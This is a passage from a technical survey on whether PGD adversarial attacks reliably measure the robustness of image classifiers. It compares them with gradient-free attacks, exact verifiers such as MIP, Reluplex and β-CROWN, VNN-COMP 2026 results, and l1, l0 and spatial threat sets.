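Tramèr and Boneh ran a similar comparison on CIFAR-10 and found no sign of masking. They trained a network on the stronger of two perturbations, one that changed each pixel by at most 4/255 and one whose changes added up to at most 2000/255. Under the limit on the sum, their gradient attack left the network with 63.1% accuracy. The Pointwise Attack, a decision-based method that resets pixels to their original values as long as the image stays misclassified, left it with 83.4%. On MNIST, the Pointwise Attack had cut the accuracy of the network trained on per-pixel changes to 15.0%, compared with 66.9% for the gradient attack.

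Thresholds are an unusually good defence on MNIST because its pixels are nearly all black or white and the permitted change is large. Photographs have pixels at every brightness, so many lie close to a filter's fixed threshold, and the usual ε of 8/255 is about a tenth of the MNIST limit. Later results on larger networks fit this. In 2024, Melamed and colleagues tested nine leading CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks, and a gradient attack with well-chosen targets succeeded on every image where AutoAttack did, including any where Square Attack had succeeded.

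Square Attack beat Auto-PGD with cross-entropy on seven of the 28 CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested at a perturbation bound of 8/255 or 0.031. None of the seven came from the standard 2017 recipe. On six, a different gradient attack did better than Square Attack, so the cross-entropy loss was mainly at fault. The seventh network had a discontinuous activation function, and its designers had reported 52.4% accuracy. Square Attack reduced that accuracy to 20.44%, while the best of AutoAttack's three gradient attacks reduced it to 32.34% and FAB broke no further images.

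### What a failed random search is worth

Comparing gradient-free and gradient attacks can also fail to reveal that a network's robustness is overestimated. On a second network by Wang and Zhang, Square Attack left 64.22% accuracy and Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 59.09%. Auto-PGD appeared stronger, as a gradient attack would on a sound network, but AutoAttack lowered accuracy to 29.35%. Both attacks had missed harmful perturbations on about 30% of images.

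For the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, we can estimate how strong the evidence from Square Attack's failure is. AutoAttack broke 4,310 of the test images that the network had classified correctly, and Square Attack alone broke 3,404 (79%) of those. Targeted Auto-PGD, a gradient attack, missed only 24 of the 4,310, so Square Attack can have added at most 24 images. If Square Attack also broke 79% of the breakable images that the gradient attack misses, there would be at most about 30 such images in the whole test set. That assumption is generous, because an image that resists one kind of search may well resist another. On the ImageNet network, Square Attack broke only 46% of the known breakable images, so its failure there is even weaker evidence.

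Random search has trouble with large images because the box around each image has too many corners to try. The box around a CIFAR-10 photograph has about 10^925 corners, and Square Attack tries 5,000 of them. It succeeds only when a series of small improvements leads to a misclassification.

Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that a variant of their search converges on smooth functions when there is no box constraint. For squares of a fixed size, however, the number of steps in the guarantee rises with the square of the number of pixels. A 224-by-224 ImageNet image has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image, so it needs about 2,400 times as many steps. The theorem also guarantees only that the search reaches a point where the gradient is close to zero, and in the toy problem every point in the harmless stretch from 0 to 0.8 meets that condition.

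In practice, the search does much better than the theorem suggests when part of the perturbation is enough to change the network's scores. At ε = 0.05, it succeeded against an ordinary ImageNet network on every image, with a median of 11 queries. When only the full perturbation changes the scores, as with a backdoor triggered only by a valid signature, the search amounts to guessing.

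## Exact verification of PGD-trained networks

Given enough time, an exact verifier either finds a harmful perturbation or proves that the threat set contains none, so it settles whether an image that survived every attack tried is robust. It also tests whether any attack that someone can run would succeed, because the verifier is itself such an attack, and no attack can break an image covered by a correct proof.

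### Relu units as linear constraints

In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) expressed the search for a harmful perturbation as a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. General-purpose solvers for such programs already existed. A network applies its weights linearly, so only the ReLU units need special treatment.

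Let x be the input of a unit and y = relu(x) its output. Suppose x always stays between a negative number l and a positive number u while the image varies within the threat set. The encoding adds a switch a for the unit:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l(1 − a), a in {0, 1}

With a = 0, the constraint y ≤ u·a forces y to be 0, and y ≥ x then allows only inputs of at most 0. The last constraint becomes y ≤ x − l, which always holds because x ≥ l. With a = 1, the last constraint becomes y ≤ x, so y equals x, and y ≥ 0 allows only inputs of at least 0. The constraints therefore reproduce relu exactly. The solver looks for a permitted image at which a wrong class outscores the correct one. If the constraints can't all be satisfied, no such image exists and the original image is robust.

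A unit whose input can't change sign within the threat set is either always off or always linear, so it needs no switch. Tight bounds l and u save a lot of work. Tjeng and colleagues first compute rough bounds by interval arithmetic, which assumes that all the inputs to a unit take their worst values at once. They solve a slower linear program only for units that the rough bounds leave undecided. They compute these bounds for the small box around each image. Computing them for all possible images instead raised the average time per image on one MNIST network from 3.5 to 58 seconds.

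### The toy problem solved exactly

The toy function h(d) = 0.5·relu(−d) + 4·relu(d − 0.8) has two relu units, which we can call left and right. For d between −1 and 1, the left unit's input ranges from −1 to 1 and the right unit's from −1.8 to 0.2. Both can change sign, so both need a switch, and there are four patterns to check:

| Left unit | Right unit | Values of d | h in this range | Highest h |
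|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | −1 to 0 | −0.5·d | 0.5 |
| off | off | 0 to 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| off | on | 0.8 to 1 | 4·(d − 0.8) | 0.8 |
| on | on | none | – | – |

The last pattern is infeasible because it requires d to be at most 0 and at least 0.8. In each of the other patterns, h is linear, so its maximum is at an end of the range. The inner maximum is 0.8, at d = 1. This is above the limit of 0.6, so the network misclassifies the input there. PGD missed this point from nine in ten starting positions. The exact calculation does not depend on a starting position, so it finds the point every time. If the network misclassified inputs only when h was above 0.9, the same table would prove the input robust.

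### Reluplex and branch and bound

With 300 undecided units, nobody can list all the patterns. Practical verifiers avoid most of them, in one of several ways.

Reluplex is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that combines case-by-case logic with arithmetic. It uses the simplex method to satisfy the linear constraints while temporarily allowing violations of the relu constraints. In the toy problem, it might try d = 0 with the right unit's output at 0.16, which would give a harmful score of 4 × 0.16 = 0.64. But relu(0 − 0.8) is 0, so this violates a relu constraint. Raising d to 0.96 repairs the violation and satisfies every constraint, so d = 0.96 is a real harmful perturbation. Reluplex splits a unit into its on and off cases only when such repairs keep failing.

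Branch and bound starts from an upper bound on the harmful score. In the toy problem, the left unit outputs at most 1 and the right unit at most 0.2, so h is at most 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3. Because this bound is above 0.6, it doesn't settle whether h can exceed 0.6, so the verifier splits on the right unit. When this unit is off, h is at most 0.5, and the whole branch is harmless. When it is on, d is at least 0.8, which turns the left unit off. The function is then linear and reaches 0.8 at d = 1, which is above 0.6. The verifier has checked two branches instead of four patterns, and in a large network one good bound can rule out an astronomical number of patterns.

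The method's speed depends on how quickly it can bound each branch. Linear programs give good bounds but run poorly on graphics processors. CROWN is faster and passes linear bounds through the network layer by layer, but it can't use the condition that a split adds. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) removed this limitation by giving each split a multiplier β.

Suppose x and y lie between −1 and 1, and a branch requires x + y ≤ 0. Without that condition, the bound on 2x + y is 3. In this branch, subtracting β(x + y) from 2x + y can't lower it if β is zero or positive, so the maximum of

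2x + y − β(x + y)

over the whole square is still a valid upper bound. With β = 1 the expression is simply x, and the bound falls to 1, which is the exact answer.

β-CROWN looks for good multipliers by following gradients, as PGD looks for perturbations, but a failed search does less damage. A poor β makes the bound loose and never makes it false. On 100 CIFAR-10 problems with a limit of one hour each, β-CROWN took 118 seconds on average and ran out of time on 3%. The published figures for an older verifier that used linear programs were 2,368 seconds and 36%.

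Later versions add cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that hold for every real input but exclude some solutions of the relaxed problem. In the toy problem, the two units are never on together, so their switches add up to at most 1. If the switches can be fractions, the encoding alone allows d = 0.1 with the switches at 0.9 and 0.6, and the new constraint excludes this. GCP-CROWN made these constraints usable in fast bound propagation. BICCOS, the method in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025), derives them from branches the verifier has already dealt with and applies them to the remaining branches.

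### How close an attack comes to the smallest perturbation

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used Reluplex to find the smallest perturbation that makes a network assign an image to a chosen wrong class. They trained two versions of a small MNIST network with three layers of 24 units, one normally and one with the PGD recipe of Mądry and colleagues. Ten images with nine wrong classes each gave 90 problems per network. For each problem, they ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, a gradient attack that tries to minimize the perturbation, and then used Reluplex in a binary search to find the true minimum to within 0.001.

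The table gives average changes per pixel for the problems that Reluplex finished.

| Network | Problems finished | Attack | Exact minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| normally trained | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| PGD-trained | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 |

On both networks, the smallest harmful perturbation the attack found was on average about 12% larger than the true minimum. An error of that size matters only when the true minimum is just inside the threat set. For example, if the smallest harmful perturbation is 0.095 and the attack finds one of 0.106, a test at ε = 0.1 wrongly counts the image as robust. On many problems, though, the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than what the attack found.

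The large misses all happened because gradient descent at first moved away from the nearest harmful point and ended at a worse local minimum. When the researchers started it a small step from the image towards the nearest harmful point, gradient descent reached that point. Small random steps helped little, so restarts would probably not have found these points either.

The study also tested whether PGD training gives real robustness or only defeats the PGD attack. Reluplex finished 35 problems on both networks, and on these PGD training raised the average minimum adversarial perturbation from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. On seven of the 35, PGD training reduced the minimum, by 12.8% on average. The factor of 4.2 may be too high, because Reluplex tended to finish the normally trained network's problems when the minimum was small. Over all 90 problems, the average smallest known perturbation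 rose from 0.061 to 0.203, a factor of 3.3, although the true minimum may be smaller for the unfinished problems.

The attack's error was about the same on both networks, so PGD training had not simply made the attack less accurate. Carlini and colleagues took this as support for Mądry and colleagues' view that first-order attacks are universal. The result does support that view, but it comes from ten images and networks with fewer than 100 units, and the attack was not PGD.

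### Exact error on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Tjeng and his co-authors compared PGD's results with exact answers on whole test sets of 10,000 images, giving the solver up to 20 minutes per image. Only two of their networks were PGD-trained, and the rest were trained on a provable bound. The error in the table is the share of test images that the network misclassifies, with or without a perturbation. Where the solver left some images unresolved, the exact error is a range.

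| Network | Relu units | ε | PGD error | Exact error | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PGD-trained** | | | | | |
| MNIST, fully connected | 400 | 0.1 | 9.03% | 9.74% | 0 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 4,804 | 0.1 | 4.10% | 4.21–7.21% | 3.00% |
| **Trained on a bound** | | | | | |
| MNIST, fully connected | 500 | 0.1 | 11.51% | 14.36–30.81% | 16.45% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 4,804 | 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 0 |
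| same design | 4,804 | 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 0 |
| same design | 4,804 | 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 0 |
| same design | 4,804 | 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 0 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 48,064 | 0.1 | 2.62% | 2.73–2.74% | 0.01% |
| same design | 48,064 | 0.3 | 19.70% | 24.12–24.19% | 0.07% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 6,244 | 2/255 | 48.23% | 49.84–50.20% | 0.36% |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 107,496 | 8/255 | 76.52% | 77.29–77.60% | 0.31% |

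The solver found a harmful perturbation for every image that PGD had broken, so the two methods' results differ only on images that PGD missed. On the PGD-trained network with 400 units, PGD missed harmful perturbations for 71 images, which refutes the claim that no such perturbation exists for images that survive PGD. These 71 are 0.8% of the images that survived PGD and 12% of the correctly classified images that an attacker could break.

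The claim about every attack has better support on the same network. The network's exact adversarial error is known, so no existing or future attack in this threat set can raise the error more than 0.71 percentage points above what this PGD run found. This settles the claim for one small network, at a third of the ε that Mądry and colleagues used on MNIST.

PGD missed more images as the threat set grew. For the small convolutional architecture trained on a bound, it missed 27 images at ε = 0.1, 114 at 0.2, 309 at 0.3 and 976 at 0.4. These networks were not PGD-trained, so the misses are not evidence against claims about PGD-trained networks, but they make it risky to assume that PGD is as accurate at 0.3 as at 0.1.

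Most of the images that PGD missed had a smallest harmful perturbation only just inside the box. Tjeng and his co-authors grouped the breakable images of these four networks by the size of that perturbation and counted how often PGD succeeded from one random start. PGD nearly always succeeded when the perturbation was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the size approached ε. The harmful values in the toy problem are also near the edge of the allowed range, only between 0.95 and 1. Tjeng and his co-authors point out that someone could make a network look robust under PGD by training it to have as many of these borderline cases as possible. More restarts would probably have found some of the missed perturbations.

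### Missed perturbations and missing proofs

For larger networks, verifiers run out of time on many images. The difference between the two measured accuracies then has two parts:

accuracy under PGD − certified accuracy = breakable images that PGD missed + robust images without a proof

For the PGD-trained network with 400 units, the difference is 0.71 points, all from perturbations that PGD missed. For the PGD-trained convolutional network, it is 3.11 points. Of these, 0.11 come from perturbations that PGD is known to have missed, and 3.00 come from inputs on which the verifier timed out, where PGD may or may not have missed a perturbation.

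A solver can time out on an image even when the network is robust on it. For the 500-unit network trained on a bound, 16.45% of images were unresolved. Many of the network's weights were close to zero, so Tjeng and his co-authors set the smallest 80% in one layer and 25% in the other to exactly zero. The error without any attack rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%, but the unresolved share fell to 3.23%. The proven upper limit on the error under attack fell from 30.81% to 18.26%, while the error the solver could demonstrate rose only from 14.36% to 15.03%. Since the pruned network behaves much like the original, the original was probably robust on most of its unresolved images.

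Wang and co-authors tested β-CROWN on seven adversarially trained networks. The table shows accuracy on 200 images per network, so one image is half a percentage point. PGD ran for 200 steps. A and B are two convolutional designs, and the other labels mark differences in training.

| Network | ε | Certified, CROWN | Certified, β-CROWN | Accuracy under PGD | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
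| MNIST, A-Adv | 0.3 | 1.0% | 70.5% | 76.5% | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10, A-Adv | 2/255 | 35.5% | 44.0% | 50.0% | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10, A-Adv-4 | 2/255 | 41.5% | 46.0% | 49.5% | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10, A-Mix | 2/255 | 23.5% | 41.5% | 53.0% | 11.5 |
| CIFAR-10, A-Mix-4 | 2/255 | 38.0% | 50.5% | 57.5% | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10, B-Adv | 2/255 | 21.5% | 46.5% | 65.0% | 18.5 |
| CIFAR-10, B-Adv-4 | 2/255 | 43.5% | 54.0% | 63.5% | 9.5 |

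A large gap between verified accuracy and accuracy under PGD can come mostly from a weak verifier rather than from attacks that PGD missed. On the MNIST network, the gap was 75.5 points with CROWN alone. β-CROWN closed 69.5 of those points on the same network, so those points were robust inputs that CROWN had failed to verify. These figures don't show how much of the remaining 6 points comes from missed attacks and how much from robust inputs that β-CROWN also failed to verify.

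The gap also limits how far any possible attack can beat PGD. On these 200 MNIST images, at the full ε = 0.3, no attack can beat it by more than 6 points. On the CIFAR-10 networks, at a quarter of the usual ε, the limit is between 3.5 and 18.5 points. These limits are much looser than the few points by which actual attacks have beaten PGD, but they also cover attacks that haven't been invented yet.

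Wang and colleagues closed the gap completely on a residual CIFAR-10 network outside this group. They certified every image that PGD had failed to break, 24.8% of the 1,000 tested, so PGD had missed no vulnerable images.

### The 2026 verification competition

Developers of verifiers compare their tools every year at VNN-COMP, where the organizers run all of them on equally expensive hardware. A correct answer earns ten points and a wrong one loses 150. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools and 24 regular sets of problems, up from 16 in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

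α,β-CROWN, which combines β-CROWN with the cutting planes described above, won with 2,344 of 2,400 points and solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months, largely with an AI coding assistant, came second with 2,278.6 points. Four tools solved every problem in a set of 100 logic formulas written as relu networks, much like those in the NP-completeness proofs, so formulas with up to 100 variables are evidently solvable in practice, whatever the worst case may be.

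The set most relevant to PGD contains two small vision transformers for CIFAR-10. Their designers trained both mainly with PGD and added a small penalty based on a provable bound to the training of one. They then attacked the test images at ε = 1/255 using 100 steps of PGD with 1,000 restarts, and discarded every image that PGD broke or that a simple verifier could easily prove robust. They drew 100 of the remaining images for each network. PGD had failed on all 200, so if the no-perturbation claim is correct, all 200 are robust.

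With 100 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN proved the network robust on 123 of the 200 images, and no tool found a harmful perturbation for any of the 200. This is the best recent evidence for the claim, because it involves a modern type of network and a thorough version of PGD. But ε was an eighth of the usual value for CIFAR-10, and α,β-CROWN left the other 77 images undecided.

There are reasons to doubt the tool ACT's reported proofs for all 200 images, which would settle the question for these networks. ACT finished tenth overall, and the organizers penalized ten of its answers on other problems. On a set of CIFAR-100 problems, it proved 35 images robust, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN. A tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. The designers had already removed every image with an easy counterexample, and they warn that the set may therefore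 not reveal faulty verifiers.

Other problem sets show that surviving PGD can be weak evidence that no violation exists. In one set about power grids, the designers adjusted the problems until a PGD attack found no violation. Exact verification then settled 68 of the 69 problems and found violations in six. However, the attack was basic, and the networks, which predict electrical flows, were not PGD-trained.

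SoundnessBench hides counterexamples where PGD rarely finds them. Of its 60 problems, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 45, proved 14 robust and got one wrong. A network can therefore contain many harmful perturbations that PGD misses and a verifier finds. The benchmark's designers had to plant these counterexamples deliberately, as with the cryptographic backdoors, so the result doesn't show how often PGD training leaves similar ones.

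Verifiers can determine exactly whether some PGD-trained networks are robust across their threat sets. Two sentence classifiers in the competition take 30 numbers as input and have one hidden layer of 128 units. Their threat sets are boxes around the numerical codes of a sentence and its rewordings. The two leading tools settled all 1,080 problems and found a misclassified point in 662 of the boxes. These classifiers were far from robust despite PGD training, but this result is not evidence that PGD is a poor test of robustness.

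### Why PGD-trained networks are hard to verify

The total number of units is a poor predictor of how long a proof will take. The residual CIFAR-10 network in Tjeng and colleagues' study has 107,496 units and took 15 seconds per image to verify on average, while the PGD-trained MNIST network with 4,804 units took 136 seconds. Proof time depends more on how many units are undecided and how many wrong classes simple bounds can rule out.

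Two of their MNIST networks have the same design and the same ε of 0.1, and differ in how they were trained:

| Training | Undecided units | Wrong classes ruled out early | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 546 | 3.1 of 9 | 136 |
| provable bound | 121 | 6.6 of 9 | 3.5 |

In principle, 546 undecided units allow about 10^164 patterns. Good bounds eliminate nearly all of them, and the solver needed no branching for at least half of the images. But on the PGD-trained network, the hardest 1% of images each required more than 20,000 linear programs.

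The training objective probably explains the difference. PGD training lowers the loss at one point of the box per image, which doesn't directly train a unit to stay on or off throughout the box. Each unit that might switch within the box loosens a provable bound, so training on such a bound favours units that don't switch.

In a study by Carlini and his co-authors, a PGD-trained network was easier to verify than a normally trained one. Reluplex finished 81 problems on the PGD-trained network and 38 on the other. The researchers suspected that the PGD-trained network made less use of its ReLU units' ability to switch on and off. But they found no significant difference in how many units switched between each image and its adversarially perturbed version, and they left the question open.

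Networks trained for verification can also be slow to verify. On six such networks in the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN left between 1.3% and 14.3% of test images undecided after 1,000 seconds per image.

The networks that verifiers handle are also much smaller than the best defences. The two vision transformers have about 70,000 parameters each, while the leading CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench have hundreds of millions. Large networks can sometimes be verified. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of a 138-million-parameter ImageNet network in the competition, but some of those properties allowed changes to only a single pixel. The 2017 CIFAR-10 network is large, was trained with PGD, and is evaluated on a large threat set (ε = 8/255). Its true robust accuracy is still unknown.

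### Rounding errors and faulty proofs

A proof of robustness is harder to check than a harmful perturbation, because the proof depends on the verifier's code and arithmetic. Such proofs assume exact real numbers, but computers round them.

The order of operations in a calculation can change its result. In the usual single-precision arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so a unit that adds 100,000,000 to an input between 0 and 1 and then subtracts 100,000,000 always returns 0. If the computer combines the two constants first, they cancel, and the unit returns the input unchanged. A verifier that uses the first order could prove that the unit always returns 0, but the proof would not hold for a program that runs the same network in the second order. With ordinary weights the differences are tiny, and they matter mainly where two classes have almost equal scores.

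Earlier editions of VNN-COMP allowed for rounding errors by accepting counterexamples that slightly violated the constraints. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changes the problem, because an input that is robust within the original box can have a counterexample in a slightly larger one. One tool could then prove an input robust while another found a counterexample, and both answers would count as correct.

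In 2026 a counterexample had to lie exactly within the box, and the organizers computed the network's output themselves with one fixed version of the software. If the output met the condition only to within 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample got its points, but the result did not count against a tool that had proved that none existed. The organizers acknowledge that their own computation also rounds, so the verdict on inputs very close to the boundary still depends on the software.

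Rounding is only one source of error. Eight of the 13 tools at least once gave an answer that the organizers counted as wrong or reported a violation without a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once, and NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, did so 94 times, including 86 times on the PGD-trained sentence classifiers. The organizers hope to eventually require every tool to output its robustness proofs so that a separate program can check them.

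## Threat sets where gradient attacks miss the worst case

Most of the networks so far were attacked under a separate limit on the change to each pixel. These limits form a box, which suits PGD unusually well. PGD moves in small steps, so it needs a connected set, preferably one that contains the straight line from its starting point to a harmful one. A box contains the straight line between any two of its points. PGD also needs a quick way to return to the nearest permitted point after each step. In a box, it can do this separately for each pixel. A pixel must stay within ε of its original value and between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and together these limits just give the pixel a shorter interval.

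The gradient must also stay informative over the distance that PGD has to cover. Melamed and colleagues found that robust networks are often close to linear between an image and its adversarial examples, so the gradient at the image predicts the effect of the attack well. If the attacker may turn a black pixel white, the gradient at black can be a poor predictor of the effect of white. In the toy problem, the threat set is an interval, which is easy to project onto, but PGD still fails because the gradient is misleading.

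Many other threat sets lack at least one of these properties. A fair test of PGD on such a set uses a network trained for that set.

### A limit on the sum of the changes

An l1 limit caps the sum of the absolute changes to an image's values. For CIFAR-10, researchers often set the cap at 12, which lets an attacker change twelve of the 3,072 values from 0 to 1, or spread smaller changes over more of them.

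The l1 ball contains every point whose absolute pixel changes from the original image add up to no more than a fixed cap. Some of these points have values below 0 or above 1, so they are not valid images. The real threat set is the part of the ball where every value is between 0 and 1. Earlier versions of PGD projected onto the ball and then clipped every value to this range. Croce and Hein (2021) showed in *Mind the Box* that the result is in the threat set but is often not the closest point in the set to the one being projected.

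Projecting onto the ball and then clipping can leave part of the cap unused. Suppose an image has two pixels, (0.8, 0.1), the total change is capped at 1, and a gradient step raises both pixels by 1, to (1.8, 1.1). The changes add up to 2, so projection onto the ball reduces each to 0.5 and gives (1.3, 0.6). Clipping then lowers the first pixel to 1 and gives (1.0, 0.6). The changes are now 0.2 and 0.5, so 0.3 of the cap is unused. The permitted image nearest to (1.8, 1.1) is (1.0, 0.9), which uses the whole cap.

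In general, let v be the size of the change to one value after the gradient step, and r the room that value has before it reaches 0 or 1. The two methods replace v as follows:

- ball, then clipping: min(max(0, v − λ), r), with λ chosen before the clipping;
- exact projection: max(0, min(v − λ, r)), with λ chosen after taking r into account.

In each case λ is the number that makes the changes add up to the cap, or zero if their total is already within it. The first method uses part of the cap on changes that clipping then removes. The exact method uses that part on values that can still change without being clipped, and Croce and Hein proved that it takes about as long to compute as projection onto the ball alone.

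Suppose the network misclassifies the two-pixel image only when the first pixel is 1 and the second is above 0.85. With the exact projection, PGD succeeds in one step. With clipping, repeated steps of the same size bring the second pixel to 0.6, 0.75, 0.825 and 0.8625, so PGD succeeds only on the fourth step. Real attacks have many more values to adjust and a limited number of steps. Croce and Hein simulated single steps and found that when a step changed fewer than about 50 values, clipping landed far inside the ball, while the exact projection reached its surface. Clipping therefore makes large parts of the threat set hard to explore.

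The direction of each step also matters. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so a value can move only about 0.5 on average in a given direction, if values are evenly spread. Using up a cap of 12 therefore means changing about 25 values. Without the limits at 0 and 1, the steepest step would put the whole cap on the one value with the largest gradient. Croce and Hein's attack, l1-APGD, starts by changing a fifth of all values per step and gradually concentrates on fewer. It also starts in a ball three times the permitted size, then shrinks the ball to twice the permitted size and finally to the permitted size.

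The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy on 1,000 test images for four networks whose training covered l1 changes. SLIDE, Tramèr and Boneh's l1 version of PGD, clips after projecting. The last column gives accuracy under an l1 version of AutoAttack.

| Network | SLIDE, 100 steps | SLIDE, ten restarts | l1-APGD, 100 steps | l1-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trained on l1-APGD | 66.6% | 65.9% | 61.3% | 60.3% |
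| Madaan and colleagues, three limits | 56.1% | 55.1% | 54.7% | 51.9% |
| three limits, AVG method | 53.8% | 52.3% | 50.4% | 46.8% |
| three limits, MSD method | 53.2% | 51.7% | 49.7% | 46.5% |

One run of l1-APGD did better than ten runs of SLIDE on every network, so restarts did not make up for SLIDE's weaker steps. The projection accounts for only part of the difference. When Croce and Hein changed only the projection, SLIDE improved slightly and l1-APGD improved more. Having SLIDE change 3% of the values per step, instead of its usual 1%, lowered accuracy on the first network from 66.6% to 64.4%.

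The gradient was informative on these networks, and PGD was weak because of how it used the gradient. An l1 version of the gradient-free Square Attack left the first network with 71.8% accuracy, over ten points more than the gradient-based l1-APGD did.

The effect on training was much larger. Croce and Hein trained a CIFAR-10 network on ten-step SLIDE. The network was robust to both SLIDE and l1-APGD at first, but after about 4,000 training steps its accuracy under 100-step l1-APGD fell to nearly zero, while it stayed robust to ten-step SLIDE. This catastrophic overfitting was known from training with FGSM, but a ten-step attack had never caused it in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests with per-pixel limits. Both SLIDE and l1-APGD are first-order attacks, so the first-order claim fails badly for this network if "PGD" means the attack used in training. Croce and Hein did not report the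 network's accuracy under much longer runs of SLIDE.

Their tentative explanation is that SLIDE always changes about the same number of values, so training covers only a narrow part of the threat set. When SLIDE changed 5% of the values per step, training no longer collapsed, but final accuracy was only around 50%. A network trained on ten-step l1-APGD had 59.7% accuracy against SLIDE and four other attacks combined, none of which were part of l1-AutoAttack.

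### Changes to a few pixels

An l0 limit caps the number of pixels the attacker may change but not the size of each change. An attacker who may change ten of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image can choose them in about 3 × 10^23 ways.

For each choice of ten pixels, the permitted changes form a box. All these boxes meet at the original image, so the set is connected, but the straight line between points in two different boxes usually leaves it. The projection takes little compute because PGD only has to keep the ten largest changes and reset the other pixels. But this rule makes it hard for PGD to replace a pixel it has already chosen. If ten pixels have already moved a long way, a small step on an eleventh is the smallest change, so the projection cancels it. Larger steps can replace a pixel, but they search its possible values more coarsely.

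Suppose the attacker may change two of three pixels, all of which start at 0 and can rise to 1, and the score for the wrong class is

0.5a + 0.1b + 0.1c + 2·relu(b + c − 1.2)

PGD starts at the original image and follows the gradient, so pixel a grows fastest. Suppose it keeps a and b and raises both to 1, for a score of 0.6. A small step on c would then be the smallest of three changes, and the projection would reset it because it keeps only the two largest. Changing b and c instead gives a score of 1.8. PGD misses this attack because b and c do harm only together, and the gradient at the original image doesn't capture their joint effect.

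Random search changes the choice of pixels directly. It swaps one changed pixel for another, tries new values and keeps the result if the score rises. If it starts from a and b, it finds the better pair as soon as it swaps a for c. This takes a few tries with three pixels, but with 1,024 a random swap makes that exchange only about once in 2,000 tries. If the attack had to change several particular pixels at once to succeed, random search might never find them.

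Measurements on trained networks also suggest that gradient attacks need many starting points here. In the 2026 frontier study, Scionis and colleagues used 2,400 of the 4,000 passes in their smallest l0 ensemble to restart one attack, σ-zero. On a network trained with PGD for l0 changes, that ensemble came 91.1% of the way to the best result from the full pool of attacks, and tripling the budget brought it to 98.2%. Because the pool contains only gradient attacks, its best result may still overstate the network's robustness.

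### Rotations and translations

An attacker can also rotate an image slightly or shift it. This changes nearly every pixel, often by a lot, but only three numbers describe the change: an angle, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift. The threat set is therefore a three-dimensional box, which is easy to project onto, and software can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to all three numbers.

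*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) compared three attacks that could rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about a tenth of its width. The gradient attack started from a random point and took 200 steps of PGD, each 1% of the permitted range, which was enough steps to cross the range twice. The second attack tried ten random transformations and kept the worst. The third tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts.

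The table gives accuracy for networks trained on random rotations and shifts from the same range. The first column is accuracy on a single random transformation.

| Dataset | Random | Gradient attack | Worst of ten | Grid of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.4% | 98.8% | 98.3% | 95.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 85.9% | 79.9% | 58.9% |
| ImageNet | 68.6% | 66.1% | 50.6% | 32.9% |

On ImageNet, 200 gradient steps lowered accuracy little more than a random transformation did, and a grid search lowered it by a further 33 points. The worst of ten random transformations also lowered accuracy more than the gradient attack did on every dataset, although finding it takes only ten passes through the network.

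The comparison is somewhat unfair to PGD, which had one starting point while the random attack had ten. If PGD started from each of those ten points and kept the worst transformation it found, it would do at least as well as the random attack. But it would then need 2,000 gradients per image, more than twice the number of plain queries the grid needs, and the grid is far stronger than the random attack.

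Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss for a few images and found many local maxima with low values. On MNIST there were fewer maxima but large flat regions, where the gradient gives no direction. The rotation angles that fooled an ImageNet network often formed several separate ranges for the same image, with harmless angles in between. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that the small number of dimensions makes the problem worse. With thousands of pixels to adjust, PGD can often get around a dip in the loss by moving in another direction, but with three numbers it has few other directions to try.

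The grid can also miss the worst case, because it skips the transformations between its points. On ImageNet, for example, its shifts are 12 pixels apart. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirmed that a grid search finds more harmful rotations and shifts than first-order methods do. It also repeated some of its own tests with a finer grid of 7,500 transformations and found only minor further drops in accuracy, so the grid's result is probably close to the true robust accuracy.

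Engstrom and colleagues trained a network on the worst of ten random transformations, which took about six times as long as ordinary training. They did not train on the gradient attack, because they expected it to miss the worst transformations, and trying the whole grid at every training step would have been too slow. The table gives accuracy under the full grid.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
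|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |
| one random transformation | 95.8% | 58.9% | 32.9% |
| worst of ten | 97.3% | 69.2% | 52.8% |

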